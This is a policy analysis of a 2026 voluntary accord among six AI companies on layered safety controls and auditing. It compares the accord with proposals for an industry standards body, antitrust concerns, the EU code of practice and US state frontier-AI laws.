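The accord of 29 September 2026 fits on one page. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
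2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This improves on the 2023 and 2024 pledges, which left most of the checking to the companies themselves. But the accord sets no standard for the controls. National Law Review points out that it also sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence, no test methods and no duty to publish what they find. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that it doesn't appoint a common auditor. The European carmakers had the opposite problem, with a precise measure and target but no way to hold an individual company to them.

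On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed on dates. The table draws on the White House statement as quoted by CNA and, at greater length, by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls that monitor its models |
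| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders can easily check some of these dates, such as whether a company has an auditor in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which thought the meeting added "heft" to the accord. But the order of the deadlines is odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. For the technical controls, the December deadline requires only a timetable.

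The White House's wording leaves unclear whether all six companies will share the same minimum standards. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company writes its own, as does the accord's opening statement that every company is responsible for developing "its own technology" safely. However, the companies also promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Those meetings could produce common standards, but that promise has no deadline unless the January standards turn out to be common.

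One company's minimum standard might be to monitor everything its AI agents do and alert staff within five minutes of a suspicious action. Another's might be to review a sample of its agents' logs once a week. Both would have minimum standards by 31 January, and the White House could truthfully announce that all the signatories had met the deadline.

The government may still supply some criteria. Kumari reports that on the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control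 of models. If the 120 days began with the charter, they end around 12 February, about two weeks after the companies' own standards are due.

#### How people read the accord

Supporters think the accord's structure matters more than its lack of detail. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". Londono (2026) takes a similar view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, but says that questions remain unanswered. National Law Review compares the four layers to risk management in banks and other regulated industries, and suggests that requiring effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", so a legislature could later add the missing standards.

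*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies are "really going to be policing each other". But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit reports or show them to rivals, and a rival that did see one might not know how strict the audit had been. By contrast, the nuclear utilities in INPO could put pressure on each other because their chief executives saw every plant's grade on the same scale.

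The accord sets no penalties, but a company that breaks it might still face legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about safety could count as deception. A case would be fairly simple if a company claimed to have an outside auditor but had never hired one, and much harder if the dispute were over whether its controls were "robust".

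Senator Bernie Sanders rejected this approach two weeks before the accord. He wanted "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Pledges have continued anyway, including the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, which add no measurable criteria.

### What an auditor can conclude

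*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) proposes that independent reviewers assess whether a company is following its own safety framework. These reviews don't require a common standard. The company and the reviewer have to settle who conducts the review, what information the reviewer sees, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect a model's development or release, and how often to repeat the review. The paper describes a minimalist option and more demanding ones for each decision, so a company could start with the minimalist options.

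A reviewer might go through the framework promise by promise. If the company promised to test each model before release, the reviewer would ask for the test results, compare their dates with the release date and interview the staff who ran the tests. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders. They also warn that reviews cost money and can leak sensitive information or damage a company's reputation.

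A review would have helped in some of the earlier disputes. Google did not initially say whether outside testers had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reviewer could have found out, but would have had more trouble deciding whether an "experimental" release counted under the commitments.

An invented example shows the limits of checking companies against their own rules. Three companies promise to filter dangerous requests, and an auditor sends each the same 1,000 test requests. The last column shows what the auditor would conclude if the industry had a common minimum of 90 percent.

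| Company's promise | Share it blocks | Did it keep its promise? | Does it meet the common minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at least 99% | 97% | No | Yes |
| Block at least 70% | 75% | Yes | No |
| Have "adequate" filters | 85% | Unclear | No |

The company with the best filters is the only one that clearly fails the compliance review. If the auditor publishes only the verdicts, customers will avoid the safest company, which will have a good reason to lower its promise to 95 percent next year. If the auditor also published the test results, readers could compare the companies, but only because the auditor used the same test on all three. If each company had chosen its own test, 97 percent on one might be easier to achieve than 75 percent on another.

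Financial auditors avoid most of this trouble because companies in a given country have to follow common accounting rules. An auditor who signs a company's accounts is saying that the accounts follow those rules, not rules the company wrote for itself. Common rules also make it easier for an auditor to resist pressure from a client. An AI company that dislikes an auditor's interpretation of "adequate" can hire a more agreeable auditor next year. It would have less to gain from switching if every auditor had to apply the same 90 percent standard.

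Even a good auditor with a good standard can't make a company act on bad results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix the faults and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she warns, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". The accord covers part of this list by requiring a board committee to make sure the company fixes problems, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify whether the company must hold back the model in the meantime.

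The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require frontier AI companies to embed outside evaluators in their development work. The evaluators would still need criteria to check that work against.

### An industry standards body

The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry organisation, could write common criteria for these companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes papers on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous abilities, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. This can help companies use the same terms and learn from each other's methods. But the Forum doesn't set a threshold that members have to meet, and it doesn't inspect them.

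In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger measure, a US-led body that would test the most advanced models before their release. It would be a public-private partnership, overseen by government and funded mostly by industry. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, the staff would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis argued that the body would need a lot of money to attract good people and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests.

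His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The industry runs and pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it. American law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to belong, so a firm that is expelled, or that leaves because it dislikes the rules, generally can't keep selling to the public.

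Without such a law, members of an AI standards body could leave, as Twitter left the disinformation code, and companies that never joined could ignore its standards. The body might still have some influence if large customers or insurers required its approval, as the nuclear utilities' insurer requires INPO membership. But its tests could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and only a company's customers and reputation would stop it from leaving after a bad result.

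Hassabis's essay prompted talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Scripps News reported in September that the talks were continuing with or without the Trump administration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was also discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them (FinanzNachrichten, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Discuss Joint AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Elon Musk suggested a simpler arrangement in which leading companies, including three or four from China, would test each other's models before release.

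Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body in a phone call that summer. His later support for the accord is consistent with this, because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and perhaps its own standards. House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "no consensus" among the companies on what the standards should be and urged them to meet and work some out with the government. If the most willing companies go ahead alone, they can agree on stricter criteria, but the careless companies they worry about may not join.

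The government also has a voluntary testing arrangement, under which companies can submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. But when Scripps News reported on it, the government had not published which models were eligible or how the review worked. Officials may well apply the same criteria to every company, but outsiders who don't know those criteria can learn little from knowing that a model was reviewed.

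### The antitrust objection

Amodei requested a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was suspicious because the companies were also asking for regulations. He called those regulations "barriers to entry" that would protect the leading companies from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic.

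Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. He argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver, and he accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Cohere competes with these companies and would have to meet whatever standard they set, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome. His concern is still reasonable, because the cost of common tests is hardest on small companies.

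The companies may not need a waiver. Lehane said OpenAI could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without one. Antitrust experts pointed out that existing doctrines allow some coordination to prevent catastrophes, and that the authorities have said companies may share information about cybersecurity.

The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree to. American courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against its harm to competition, but they tend to condemn an agreement to restrict output without making that comparison. An agreement to use the same biological tests and publish the results would probably be fairly safe, while an agreement to delay all new models by six months would be much riskier, even if the companies had good reasons for it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks its contributors whether a safety agreement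 to slow the release of new capabilities is ordinary cooperation or needs special protection.

A common threshold falls between these two. Companies that agree not to release a model that helps more than a certain share of novices with a dangerous task are setting a safety standard, but also agreeing to keep some products off the market. The antitrust risk is therefore highest for thresholds, the part of shared criteria that AI pledges most lack. A government body could reduce this risk by consulting smaller companies and then setting the threshold itself, which would also address part of Gomez's complaint.

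### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has gone further than the United States in connecting a voluntary code to a law. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act states these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, to explain how companies can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

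By August 2025, companies had responded in three ways:

| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |

xAI said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. But a company that doesn't sign remains subject to the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. This removes much of the advantage of free riding. Signing mainly gives a company a clearer route to compliance and probably fewer questions from the European Commission.

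The safety chapter gives companies more of a common definition than the Seoul commitments did. Every signatory must consider the same four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also define measurable levels of risk, explain which levels they consider acceptable, report to the Commission on each model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

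But each company still chooses its own levels, as it does under the Seoul commitments. The Commission, however, can challenge a level it considers too lenient, and it can compare all the companies' confidential reports, which no customer or rival can do. A common minimum could develop from its decisions if it uses these powers consistently. If it mostly checks that each company has written the required documents, the code will have much the same weakness as Responsible Care's audited management systems.

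Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the market and impose fines. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million. A fine that large is enough to change what a profit-seeking company does if it expects the Commission to notice and prove a breach.

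### Following a framework or meeting a threshold

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. California's came first and took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

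Under California's law, a company can no longer quietly ignore its own framework, as it could under a voluntary pledge. The law also sets a common definition of catastrophic risk, but it lets each company decide how to measure that risk and how much of it to accept. In the example of the three filters, California could fine the company that blocked 97 percent of dangerous requests after promising 99, but not the one that blocked 75 percent after promising 70.

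Once a framework is enforceable, a company's lawyers have a reason to replace "we will block at least 99 percent" with "we will use appropriate filters", which can make the framework less informative than it was before. Anthropic's separate document for complying with the California law, which was less detailed than its voluntary policy, may be an early example. The size of the fine limits both the pressure to comply and the incentive to write vaguely. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005 percent of revenue, so damage to its reputation would probably matter more.

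A law with a common threshold would instead set the result required of every company, as the EU's 2009 law did for cars. A company could then no longer gain an advantage by promising less. A comparable AI law might forbid companies to release a model if more than 10 percent of novices in a specified trial completed a dangerous laboratory task with its help. It could set different duties for companies that release their models' weights.

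Legislators haven't set a common measure and threshold for AI, partly because they lack a measure they trust. A legislature that wrote one of today's incomplete tests of biological risk into law could be stuck with it for years. A law that enforces companies' own frameworks can take effect now and produce incident reports and published methods that could help someone design a better test. Under the EU's AI Act, companies can rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard is available, and a standards body could put a common measure and threshold into that standard without a new law.
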